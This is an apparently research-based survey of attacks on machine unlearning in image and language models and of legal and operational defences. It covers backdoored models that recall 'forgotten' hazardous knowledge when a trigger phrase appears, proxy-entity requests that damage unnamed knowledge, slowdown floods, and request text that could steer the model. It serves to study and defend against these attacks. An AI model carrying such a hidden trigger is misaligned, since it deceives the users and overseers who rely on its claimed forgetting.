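The attack can also damage a model's reasoning while leaving its answers correct. On a smaller model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B, the loss in reasoning quality grew from 40% to 70% as the share of data covered by the requests rose from 2% to 10%. Models that do not write out their reasoning were also vulnerable. On the TOFU benchmark, with the unlearning method RMU, a deliberately chosen request removed nearly all of Mistral 7B's ability to answer the targeted questions, while a random request reduced it by about 38%.

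Attackers without access to the model or its data can use another model to prepare the request. In one test, the attacker took texts from a Twitter dataset and the provider unlearned them from a model trained on SST-2. The attack transferred well between models, but the published scores are scaled to the best result, so they do not show how often it succeeded. This version also works only if the provider unlearns text without checking whether the model trained on it.

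### Forgetting that a trigger undoes

Unlearning tends to leave knowledge in the model, so someone who controls the process can keep a way to reach it. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built models that pass the usual tests of forgetting but recall the supposedly forgotten material when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt.

The attacker copies some of the forget set, adds the trigger to the copies and trains on

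ℓ_f(D_f) + γ · ℓ_r(D_r ∪ D_p)

where D_f is the forget set, D_r the retain set and D_p the triggered copies. The model learns to suppress the material in its ordinary form and to preserve it when the trigger is there. These aims conflict, since the two versions of each text are almost identical, and the result depends heavily on the trigger's position.

A trigger at the start of the prompt worked much better than one in the middle or at the end. Shang and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks. A language model computes how much weight, or attention, each word should give to the words before it, and the first few positions receive far more than their meaning justifies, so a trigger there influences everything that follows. The researchers also added a training term that keeps the model's internal signals at these positions close to those of an honestly unlearned model when the trigger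 is absent, and close to the original model's when it is present.

The table gives results on three benchmarks. For the two MUSE sets, one of books and one of news articles, the score measures how closely the model reproduces the original text. For WMDP-Bio, the score is accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gets about 25%.

| Benchmark, model and method | Original model | Honest unlearning | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
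|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Books, ICLM-7B, NPO | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| MUSE-News, Llama-2-7B, NPO | 56.3 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
| WMDP-Bio, Zephyr-7B, RMU | 67.1 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 58.1 |
| WMDP-Bio, Zephyr-7B, NPO | 67.1 | 22.8 | 29.1 | 38.7 |

The explanation was tested by blocking all attention to the first eight positions in the books model's input. With the trigger present, the model's score for reproducing text fell from 90.7 to 0.1, and its score on questions about the books' content fell from 55.5 to 40.8. Without the trigger, the question score rose from 24.4 to 32.9, so the trigger's advantage on questions shrank from 31 points to 8. Blocking these positions disabled most of the backdoor but also weakened the forgetting a little.

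The attacker has to run the unlearning, because the triggered copies must go into the retain term and an outside requester can submit only a forget set. The attacker could be, for example, a company that publishes an open model and says it has removed some hazardous knowledge. *From Anchors to Supervision* cites the study as a reason to distrust forget sets supplied by users, which goes beyond its result. In image models, by contrast, an outsider can activate a backdoor by having camouflage data deleted. The language model attack puts people who rely on the published model at risk, and they would find it hard to test the model because they don't know the trigger.

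### Damaging a subject that nobody named

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the requester submits only the names of real entities, such as people or companies, that are eligible for removal. When the provider removes them, the model loses its knowledge of something else.

The attack exploits superposition. A network that represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions has to store them in overlapping directions, so an update that moves one concept can also move another. Li and colleagues measure the overlap between two entities at layer l by

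ρ = cos(h̃₁, h̃₂), with h̃ = C^(−1/2) · h

where h is the model's internal signal for an entity's name and C is the covariance matrix of these signals across all the entities. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) removes the directions that nearly all entities share. The attacker requests removal of entities whose overlap with the target is at least 0.9 in several layers, leaving out any that overlap with almost everything.

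The experiments tested gradient ascent and NPO on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The entities in the forget requests came from a pool of 100,000 Wikidata entries, and the targets came from general facts, medical terms and demographic groups. Another model graded the answers about each entity from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Llama with gradient ascent, including a repair step that the provider can run.

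| Domain | Target, before | Target, after | Target, repaired | Requested entities, before | Requested entities, after | Requested entities, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.590 |
| Medical terms | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.655 |
| Demographic groups | 0.850 | 0.281 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.382 | 0.460 |

For demographic groups, the model ended up with less knowledge of the targets than of the entities in the request. One attacked model repeated the word "known" when asked what Nintendo is. When asked to describe Nintendo as a medical technology provider, it made up a justification, although the original model had refused to give that description.

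Averaged over both models and methods, the target's score fell by 0.331 after chosen requests and by 0.052 after random requests of the same size. Scores for unrelated entities fell by 0.082 and 0.027, respectively. Li and colleagues matched the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so part of the gap could come from chosen entities being easier to remove. Using fewer training passes does not avoid the problem, because the model also forgets less of what it was asked to forget. As the number of passes rose from one to eight, the drop in the target's score grew from 0.066 to 0.855, and the drop for the requested entities grew from 0.033 to 0.800.

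An attacker without access to the target model's internals can measure overlap on a related model instead. Entities chosen on Qwen 2.5 14B did about as much damage to the 7B model as entities chosen on the 7B model itself. A related 3B model was less useful. For medical terms with NPO, entities chosen on it lowered the target's score by 0.090, hardly more than the 0.085 from random requests.

The attacker also needs to be able to request the removal of many entities. The smallest pool of candidates that Li and colleagues tried had 10,000, while a person who can only ask about themselves has one. Li and colleagues point out that the chosen entities need not resemble the target, so a reviewer may see no connection. The names of the chosen entities and the target shared few letters, but their average similarity in meaning was 0.657 on a scale where 1 is identical, so some pairs might still look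 related.

Their defence leaves the unlearning method unchanged. Before unlearning, the provider measures the overlap between the requested entities and a list of entities it wants to protect. Afterwards it retrains the model on the protected entities at risk, without reviving the requested ones. To do this, it removes from the repair gradient g_V any component that would also restore the requested entities, whose gradient is g_U:

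g_V − max(0, ⟨g_V, g_U⟩/‖g_U‖²) · g_U

The repair restored most of the target's score in every domain. But for general facts on Llama, the entities named in the forget requests also regained about half of the score they had lost, so people entitled to deletion would get only part of what they asked for. These entities regained little on Qwen, where unlearning had removed less.

The provider must also know in advance what to protect. In the experiments, the protected list included every target the attacker could pick, but an attacker who chose something outside the list would avoid the defence. The provider could instead check the model's answers after unlearning, but with one question per entity this missed 25% to 35% of the targets that the overlap measure had marked as vulnerable.

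### Long streams of requests

The damage from even harmless requests accumulates. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, expects real services to receive far more than 20 requests and reports that each one often lowers the model's performance by much more than 3%. If each request removed 3% of the remaining performance, 20 requests would leave 54% of the original. Unlearning the data from all past requests together avoids this accumulation, but the provider has to redo a growing job with each new request.

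In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested streams of up to 300 requests on five models with up to 14 billion parameters. The requests came from 600 synthetic texts containing personal information, copyrighted material and harmful content. Repeated requests with similar wording lower the probability of the words they share until the model can hardly use them. Ren and colleagues' attacker deliberately causes this effect with the word "please".

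The unlearning method FIT first drops passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving them out noticeably changes the loss. It then estimates how much the model relies on each remaining text, and uses a harsh unlearning method where the reliance is low and a mild one where it is high. For each text, it updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most.

The table shows Llama 3 8B after 300 requests. The first two scores measure how closely the model matches one that never saw the deleted texts, on those texts and on the retained ones. A score of 1 is a perfect match. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

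| Method | Match on deleted texts | Match on retained texts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0% |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| ALKN, an earlier method for streams | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

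Gradient ascent had scored zero on both matches by the 60th request. Without the choice between harsh and mild methods, FIT's GSM8K score fell to 14.1%. On Qwen3-14B, FIT kept general knowledge almost intact but scored 74.3% on GSM8K, against 84.8% for the comparison model.

Xu and colleagues list floods of malicious requests as a threat, but the request streams they test contain no hostile requests. Their attacks try to recover deleted knowledge by fine-tuning the model again or storing its parameters with less precision. A hostile stream would probably be harder to handle. An attacker could send texts that differ enough to pass the filter but still share a few common words, or texts that the model seems not to rely on, which would make FIT apply its harshest method.

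### Letting the provider write the forget set

Several of these attacks need control over the wording of the forget set, and *From Anchors to Supervision* takes that control away from the requester. The user submits only a name, perhaps with a one-line description, and a system called MAGE works out what the model knows about it:

1. It asks the model about the target ten times and keeps the people, places and events that come up repeatedly.
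2. It asks about those in turn and builds a graph in which stronger links mean more frequent joint mentions.
3. It follows the strong links to write questions whose answer is the target, which become the forget set.
4. It writes similar questions about closely related subjects, which the model should continue to answer.

The provider then runs an ordinary unlearning method on the result. Because the text comes from what the model recalls, this should also avoid the harm that *Confess What You Know* attributes to unfamiliar text.

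The table compares MAGE with other ways of writing a forget set, using RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. The results are for Llama-2-7B after unlearning with NPO, averaged over eight people.

| Source of the forget set | Knowledge of the target (lower is better) | Knowledge of related subjects | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
| Wikipedia, filtered and checked (RWKU) | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 |
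| Wikipedia, written by GPT-4o (ELUDe) | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.153 |
| Direct questions to the model | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.466 |
| MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |

MAGE removed the most knowledge of the target without using any outside text. It also reduced the model's knowledge of related subjects by over 40% and its trivia score by more than half, so the harm is large even without an attacker. The tradeoff was better with gradient ascent, where MAGE removed more knowledge of the target than RWKU's forget set did and reduced knowledge of related subjects to the same level, 0.638.

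MAGE is weaker for obscure people, who may be the ones most likely to ask for deletion. On TOFU's invented authors, NPO with MAGE's forget set lowered the model's score on the deleted facts from 0.949 to 0.249, while the benchmark's own forget set lowered it to 0.034. MAGE missed some facts entirely, such as an author's gender and parents' jobs.

Results hardly changed when the share of factually correct questions in the forget set varied from none to all. The update therefore seems to act more on the model's associations with a name than on particular facts, so it is important that the provider has the right name.

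A provider that writes its own forget sets stops the attacker from adding "please" or optimised tokens, and from submitting another person's private text. Other attacks remain:

- The proxy attack works as before, since its requests are already nothing more than names.
- The target's name can still become an accidental trigger that lowers accuracy on unrelated questions containing it.
- Attackers can name someone else, so the provider still has to check who is asking. A short request is easier to review than a long text, but it does not prove the requester's identity.
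- Each name costs a lot of computing. For a famous person, MAGE needed about 88 rounds of up to ten questions each, or nearly 900 calls to the model, before any unlearning began. Obscure names needed about 140 calls.
- An attacker could put instructions in the optional description to influence what the model recalls. The researchers did not test this, and a provider could prevent it by accepting only names from a fixed list.
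- A dishonest provider gains freedom, because the requester no longer knows which text the model unlearned and has even less chance of noticing a hidden trigger.

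## How should an operator handle deletion requests it cannot trust?

A provider can seldom refuse a deletion request just because it looks suspicious, but it has a lot of freedom in how it carries the request out, and the most useful defences rely on that freedom. European law limits refusals, identity checks and delays, but it doesn't prescribe an unlearning method or require a provider to keep training on the data that remains.

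### What the GDPR allows

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. Someone who gave consent can withdraw it, and the provider must erase the data unless it has another legal basis for using it. If the provider relied on its own legitimate interests, the person has to object, and the provider can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. A provider that relies on consent to train on personal data therefore has less room to contest a suspicious request.

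The exceptions cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims, but not damage to a commercial model. The research exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, so it might help a university facing a mass deletion but not a company whose classifier has lost a few points of accuracy.

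The right to erasure covers only personal data about the requester. Many of the hostile requests researchers have tested involve pictures of deer and airplanes or readings from simulated robots. A provider could refuse to erase these without proving abuse, although an image stored under a user's account may count as data about that user. In Li and colleagues' attack on language models, the requester names many unrelated people and companies but has a right to erasure only for their own name.

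Article 12 of the GDPR gives the provider one month to tell the requester what it has done, and two more months if the requests are complex or numerous. If the provider refuses, it must explain why within the first month and mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. It can ask for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. If a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because it is repetitive, the provider can charge a reasonable fee or refuse, but it has to prove that the request qualifies.

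### Refusing a request because of its purpose

In 2023 an Austrian man subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician. Thirteen days later he asked for a copy of the data the company held about him. The company refused, citing published reports that he regularly signed up for newsletters to make such requests and then claim compensation. He demanded at least €1,000. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a person's first request could be excessive.

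The CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), decided on 19 March, answered that it could. The company must prove that the person met the formal conditions but acted with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for gaining an advantage from the GDPR. Courts must read this exception narrowly, and companies may use it only in exceptional cases. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), the relevant circumstances include whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon afterwards they made the request, how they behaved, and whether they had made similar claims against other companies.

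The German court then ruled for the company on 1 July 2026. *Abusive DSARs after Brillen Rottler and the EDPB's VRT/NOYB decision*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists the evidence. The man had given his full name when an email address was enough. The newsletter advertised discounts at shops in one German region, and the online shop did not deliver to Austria. He also missed the hearing, which the court had ordered him to attend.

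The judgment concerns access to data, but the rule on refusals that the CJEU interpreted, Article 12(5), applies to every right in Articles 15 to 22, including erasure. The CJEU also relied on a general principle that nobody may use EU law for abusive or fraudulent ends. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, applied the same reasoning to complaints. A court would therefore probably accept that an erasure request can be abusive.

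It is less clear what would make an erasure request abusive. The CJEU asked whether the man wanted to learn how the company used his data and check that the use was lawful. The equivalent question for erasure is probably whether the requester wants the provider to stop using the data. A camouflage attacker does want that, because the attack depends on it. The better argument for abuse is that the attacker supplied the data only to delete it later. Slowdown attacks fit the judgment more closely, since A&O Shearman lists generating costs for the company as a possible sign of abusive intent.

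Proof is the bigger obstacle. To show that a requester planted camouflage, the provider would normally have to find the poison that the camouflage hides. Once it has found the poison, it can delete both and no longer needs to refuse the request. If it can't find the poison, it has only a suspicion, which is not enough for a refusal.

Coordinated requests are also hard to refuse. The EDPB's decision in July concerned a complaint that the privacy group NOYB had organised against the broadcaster VRT, using preset criteria and automated tools to choose its targets. The EDPB did not consider planning and coordination abusive in themselves, and it gave weight to the lack of proof that NOYB or the complainant wanted money. The organisers of a data strike could rely on the same reasoning.

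The European Commission has proposed making abusive access requests easier to refuse. Its draft Digital Omnibus regulation would require companies to prove abuse only to a "reasonable level", according to HSF Kramer, another law firm. The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator already accepts that a request may be manifestly unfounded if it is "malicious in nature", but the threshold there is also high.

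### Does the right to erasure reach the model?

If a model contains no personal data, the provider has to erase the record only from its dataset. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that not every trained model is free of personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training subjects' personal data is insignificant, both directly from the model and through queries. Regulators judge this case by case. The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model.

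Even without a deletion request, a national authority can order the deletion of unlawfully processed data, though this may be technically complex for AI models (Velli, 2024). The law firm CMS adds in its summary, *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, that authorities might order a company to erase all or part of a dataset or retrain a model.

The French regulator, CNIL, has published more practical advice. Under its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights*, people's rights apply to any model that is not anonymous. Another version of the guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, allows a provider to consider disproportionate cost and complexity. *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a trade news report from PPC Land, explains that a provider may retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. If retraining is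 disproportionate, the provider must use other measures, such as robust filters on the model's output.

An output filter does not change the model's weights, so a hostile deletion request cannot steer or damage the model, but a camouflage attack can still take effect when the model is next retrained.

Like the GDPR, California's Consumer Privacy Act sets a deadline for responding to requests and lets a business refuse a manifestly unfounded or excessive request or charge a fee for it. The deadline is 45 days, which the business can extend once by another 45. A business that refuses or charges a fee must prove that the request was manifestly unfounded or excessive. The right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the consumer, which may exclude data scraped from other websites. A business can also keep information that it reasonably needs for security, an exception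 with no direct counterpart in Article 17 of the GDPR. Under an amendment passed in 2024, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, but the law does not explain how to delete it from them.

### Checking identity and recording where data came from

An operator should first check that the requester is who they claim to be. In the 551 European erasure decisions reviewed in *One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest* (Mantelero, 2026), regulators repeatedly ruled that a company may not demand a copy of an identity card by default. Someone who sends a request while logged in to their account should not need to provide one, and in doubtful cases a company can ask for details such as previous usernames or the registration date.

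Mantelero suggests that erasure requests may not need strong identity checks, because deleting data does not disclose it to anyone. But when deletion changes a model, an attacker could do harm by impersonating other people and requesting deletion of the records that matter most to the model. A confirmation message to the account holder would prevent this.

Identity checks do little against the other attacks, because the attackers delete records they supplied themselves. Checks at sign-up are more useful, since they make it harder to open many accounts.

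The provider should also log who supplied each record, when, in which upload and which models it used the record for. It can then show users a list of their records to choose from. Mantelero argues that organisations should be able to require people to try such self-service tools before they make a formal request. At present, a provider can't ignore a valid request that arrives through another of its official channels.

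### Deleting everything a contributor supplied

With these records, the provider can delete all of a contributor's data at once. If one account supplied both the poison P and the camouflage C, deleting everything from that account leaves only the clean data, and the attack fails. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoor attack can't be carried out if the provider supports only this kind of deletion. The attack requires the provider to tell two uploads apart and delete just one.

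The defence fails if the attacker uses two accounts, one to supply the poison and the other the camouflage. When the second account leaves, the provider deletes all of its records, but the first account's poison remains.

A limit on how much data each account can contribute increases the number of accounts an attacker needs. With a limit of 50 images, UBA-Inf's 600 poison images and 200 camouflage images would take 16 accounts. *ReVeil*'s patch backdoor would take about 360 on a dataset of 50,000 clean images, because it needs roughly 3,000 poison images and 15,000 camouflage images. But a single account could still carry out Marchant and colleagues' slowdown attack on MNIST, which used only 40 images.

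Contributor-wide deletion also affects honest users. Someone who wants one embarrassing photo removed would lose everything else they had uploaded, and might decide not to ask. Article 12 requires companies to make it easier for people to exercise their rights, so a provider that offered only complete deletion could be breaking the law.

A provider can get much of the benefit by deleting only what the person asked for and storing the rest of that person's contributions, but leaving them out of training until it has examined them. It doesn't have to prove abuse, because the GDPR gives nobody a right to have their data used for training. If the contributor is honest, the model loses some useful data for a while.

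If one person uses several accounts, the provider could set aside records from accounts that appear linked, for example because they share a payment card or uploaded similar files minutes apart. This may require keeping some information about people who have left. Mantelero describes a Swedish case in which a media company was allowed to keep payment identifiers, despite an erasure request, to stop people from abusing free trials. A provider could make a similar argument about repeated poisoning, but it would have to show that its interest outweighs the person's.

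Linking accounts also creates a new opening for attackers, who could imitate the upload patterns of honest contributors to get the provider to set aside those contributors' data too. The provider should therefore review linked records instead of deleting them automatically.

### Matching and screening the request

The provider should unlearn its own stored copy of a record, never the copy a requester submits. This stops attacks that rely on altered or invented records. For a language model, the provider can write the forget set itself, but this does not stop attacks that work through names alone.

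A provider that has not kept copies or hashes of its training data could use membership inference to test whether the model was trained on the submitted record. Liu and colleagues list this as an alternative to comparing hashes. It is weaker than hashing because membership inference makes mistakes and may classify a slightly altered training image as a member. Neither check stops a request to delete data the attacker planted in the training set.

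The next step is to look for records whose deletion would have an unusual effect. In one approach that Liu and colleagues describe, the provider compares the gradients of the requested records with those of other records in the same class, removes the ones that stand out from the request, and unlearns the rest. In another, the provider compares the model's performance on clean data with its performance on the requested data, and rejects the request if the gap is too large.

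Influence functions can estimate how far a deletion would move the model's parameters, but they require a lot of computation for large networks. If the operator uses an approximate deletion method, it may be simpler to run the update on a copy of the model and measure what changes.

Dropping a genuine record from a request means refusing part of it, so the provider would have to notify the person and justify the decision. The provider would also be refusing the people whose data has the most influence. Screening should affect only how the provider deletes a record, not whether it does. The provider can erase a flagged record from the dataset immediately, leave it out of the quick model update, and remove its influence at the next full retraining.

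Retraining the model from scratch to delete flagged records defeats attacks that exploit the approximate update, such as Ma and colleagues' condensed images. It does not stop camouflage attacks, so the provider should also examine the contributor's other records when a record is flagged.

### Batching and rate limits

A provider that retrains for every flagged request would do the extra work a slowdown attacker wants to cause. It can avoid this by retraining on a fixed schedule. A provider that retrains once a month does so 12 times a year, no matter how many hostile requests arrive or how many accounts send them. In Marchant and colleagues' longest test on Binary-MNIST, an attacker forced about 38 retrainings by requesting the deletion of 500 planted records one at a time. On a monthly schedule, the provider would have retrained once if all 500 requests had arrived in the same month.

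Monthly batches fit the GDPR's timetable reasonably well. Article 12 gives the provider one month to tell the person what it has done, while Article 17 requires the erasure itself "without undue delay". Mantelero cites a Swedish decision that allows a company to tell the person within the month that erasure has begun and the maximum time it will take. The company normally doesn't have to send another message when it finishes, unless the person asks for one. A provider could therefore delete the stored record at once and tell the person when the model will next be updated. A regulator might still object to a long wait, especially for sensitive data.

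Limiting how many requests each account can make matters less once the provider processes requests in batches, and it carries a legal risk. In a Danish case that Mantelero describes, a company flooded with robot-generated requests could not disregard those that did not follow its semi-automated procedure. A provider can queue excess requests but shouldn't discard them.

Batching also makes attacks harder to time. Di and colleagues' attacker wants the model to fail shortly before an election. If the provider updates once a month, the attacker has to send the request early, and the fault may appear weeks before it is useful, giving the provider longer to find it. Publishing fewer models would also give adaptive requesters less to react to, although the known attacks on SISA only require seeing the first model.

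Retraining a large language model even 12 times a year would be far too expensive. The provider has to delete the stored data, use approximate updates or output filters in the meantime, and remove the data's influence completely when it trains the next model.

### Limiting what one update can do

If the provider uses an approximate method, it can limit how far each request moves the parameters. In the earlier gradient ascent example, capping the gradient's size at 0.05 would cut the attacker's advantage from 80 times to 5 times. For honest requests that exceeded the cap, the method would only partly remove the data's influence, so the provider should process those requests again at the next retraining. The defence in *FedMUA* similarly limits large updates in federated learning.

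Liu and colleagues also describe monitoring the model during the update and stopping if something looks wrong. This suits attacks that do rapid damage, but an observer would see nothing unusual while camouflage data was being deleted correctly.

Limits on the update cannot protect against people who request deletion of the genuine records whose loss does the most harm, so the provider has to replace the lost data. Private publication helps against adaptive requesters but greatly reduces accuracy.

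### Testing the new model before release

Before releasing an updated model, the provider should compare it with the previous one, testing each class and group of people separately. Overall accuracy is not enough, because several attacks damage only one class, one group or questions with a particular wording. Tests of a language model should also include reworded questions, to catch attacks like the one Ren and colleagues describe.

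If a batch of requests lowers accuracy, the provider can find the cause by repeatedly splitting the batch in half and testing each half on a copy of the model. At 10,000 requests a year, a monthly batch would contain about 833, and finding one harmful request among them would take about ten rounds. This works only if a single request does the damage by itself, so an attacker could defeat the search by spreading the harm over many requests.

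Backdoor scanners should run before and after each batch of deletions. The provider also has to decide how much suspicious behaviour to tolerate, a threshold that Wang and colleagues leave to the provider. Before any deletion, their trigger lowered the robot's reward by more than 10% in three of six settings, and by more than 20% in one of those three. A provider that tolerated losses of up to 10% would have caught the backdoor early in those three settings, but only if it had known which trigger to test.

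When a test fails, the provider can restore a saved copy of the previous model. That copy still reflects all the data deleted since then through honest requests, so the provider has to repeat those deletions before using it for long. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) found that many organisations excluded backups from erasure by default without justifying it.

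The table shows which measures work against which attacks. "Partly" means that some attacks of that kind get through or that an attacker who knows about the measure could probably avoid it.

| Measure | Camouflage and dormant backdoors | Slowdown | Harmful choice of genuine records | Altered or invented records | Adaptive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | No | No | Only against impersonation | No | No |
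| Deleting all of a contributor's data | Yes, if the attacker has one account | Yes, if the attacker has one account | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Unlearning only stored copies | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient or influence screening | Partly | Partly | Finds the records but gives no ground to refuse | Partly | No |
| Monthly batches | Delays the attack | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Retraining from scratch | No, completes the attack | No | No | Yes | Partly |
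| Private publication | No | No | No | No | Yes, with a large loss of accuracy |
| Tests before release | Partly | No | Detects the damage | Partly | No |
| Collecting replacement data | No | No | Yes, if similar data is available | No | No |

Contributor-wide deletion does well in the table because it prevents attackers from choosing which records to delete. An attacker with enough accounts can get around this by putting one record, or one kind of record, in each account.

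### What a filter does to honest requesters

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 deletion requests in a year and 10 of them are hostile. Its filter catches 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Honest | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 209 | about 9,791 | 10,000 |

The filter stops nine of the ten hostile requests, but it also delays or refuses about 200 honest people, so only about 4% of the requests it flags are hostile. To raise that share to half, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest request in 1,100.

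Existing filters are far from that. The uncertainty test that Huang and colleagues tried wrongly rejected 10% of clean images. At that rate, a filter would flag honest requests from about 1,000 people each year.

Human review can reduce mistakes. At half an hour each, 209 requests would take about 105 hours a year, which a company of that size could manage. But the inspectors that Han and colleagues cite missed most clean-label poison, and reviewers who looked only at the images would probably miss most of it too. They would probably do better with account histories, which could show that several new accounts had uploaded similar files on the same day.

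Whether one missed request matters depends on whether the ten requests came from one attacker or several. If ten separate attackers each sent one, one attack succeeds. If a single attacker split the camouflage equally among the ten, the provider would delete only a tenth of it, and the backdoor would probably stay weak, because an attack like UBA-Inf needs nearly all its camouflage deleted.

Most organisations receive so few erasure requests that they can examine each one by hand and don't need an automatic filter. In the EDPB's survey of 764 organisations, about 70% received fewer than ten a year, and most had received none in the previous two years. More than half of the organisations were public bodies, so the figures may not be representative of companies that train models on user data.

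The harm to honest people depends mostly on what the provider does after flagging a request. If it erases the stored record and leaves the model update to the next monthly retraining, 200 people wait a few weeks longer. If it refuses their requests, it has to prove abuse in each case, and a filter that is wrong 96% of the time can't prove that. Each person could complain to a regulator or go to court. They might also claim compensation. The CJEU held in *Brillen Rottler* that a breach of the right of access can justify damages even when the company has not misused any data, and the same reasoning could apply to erasure.
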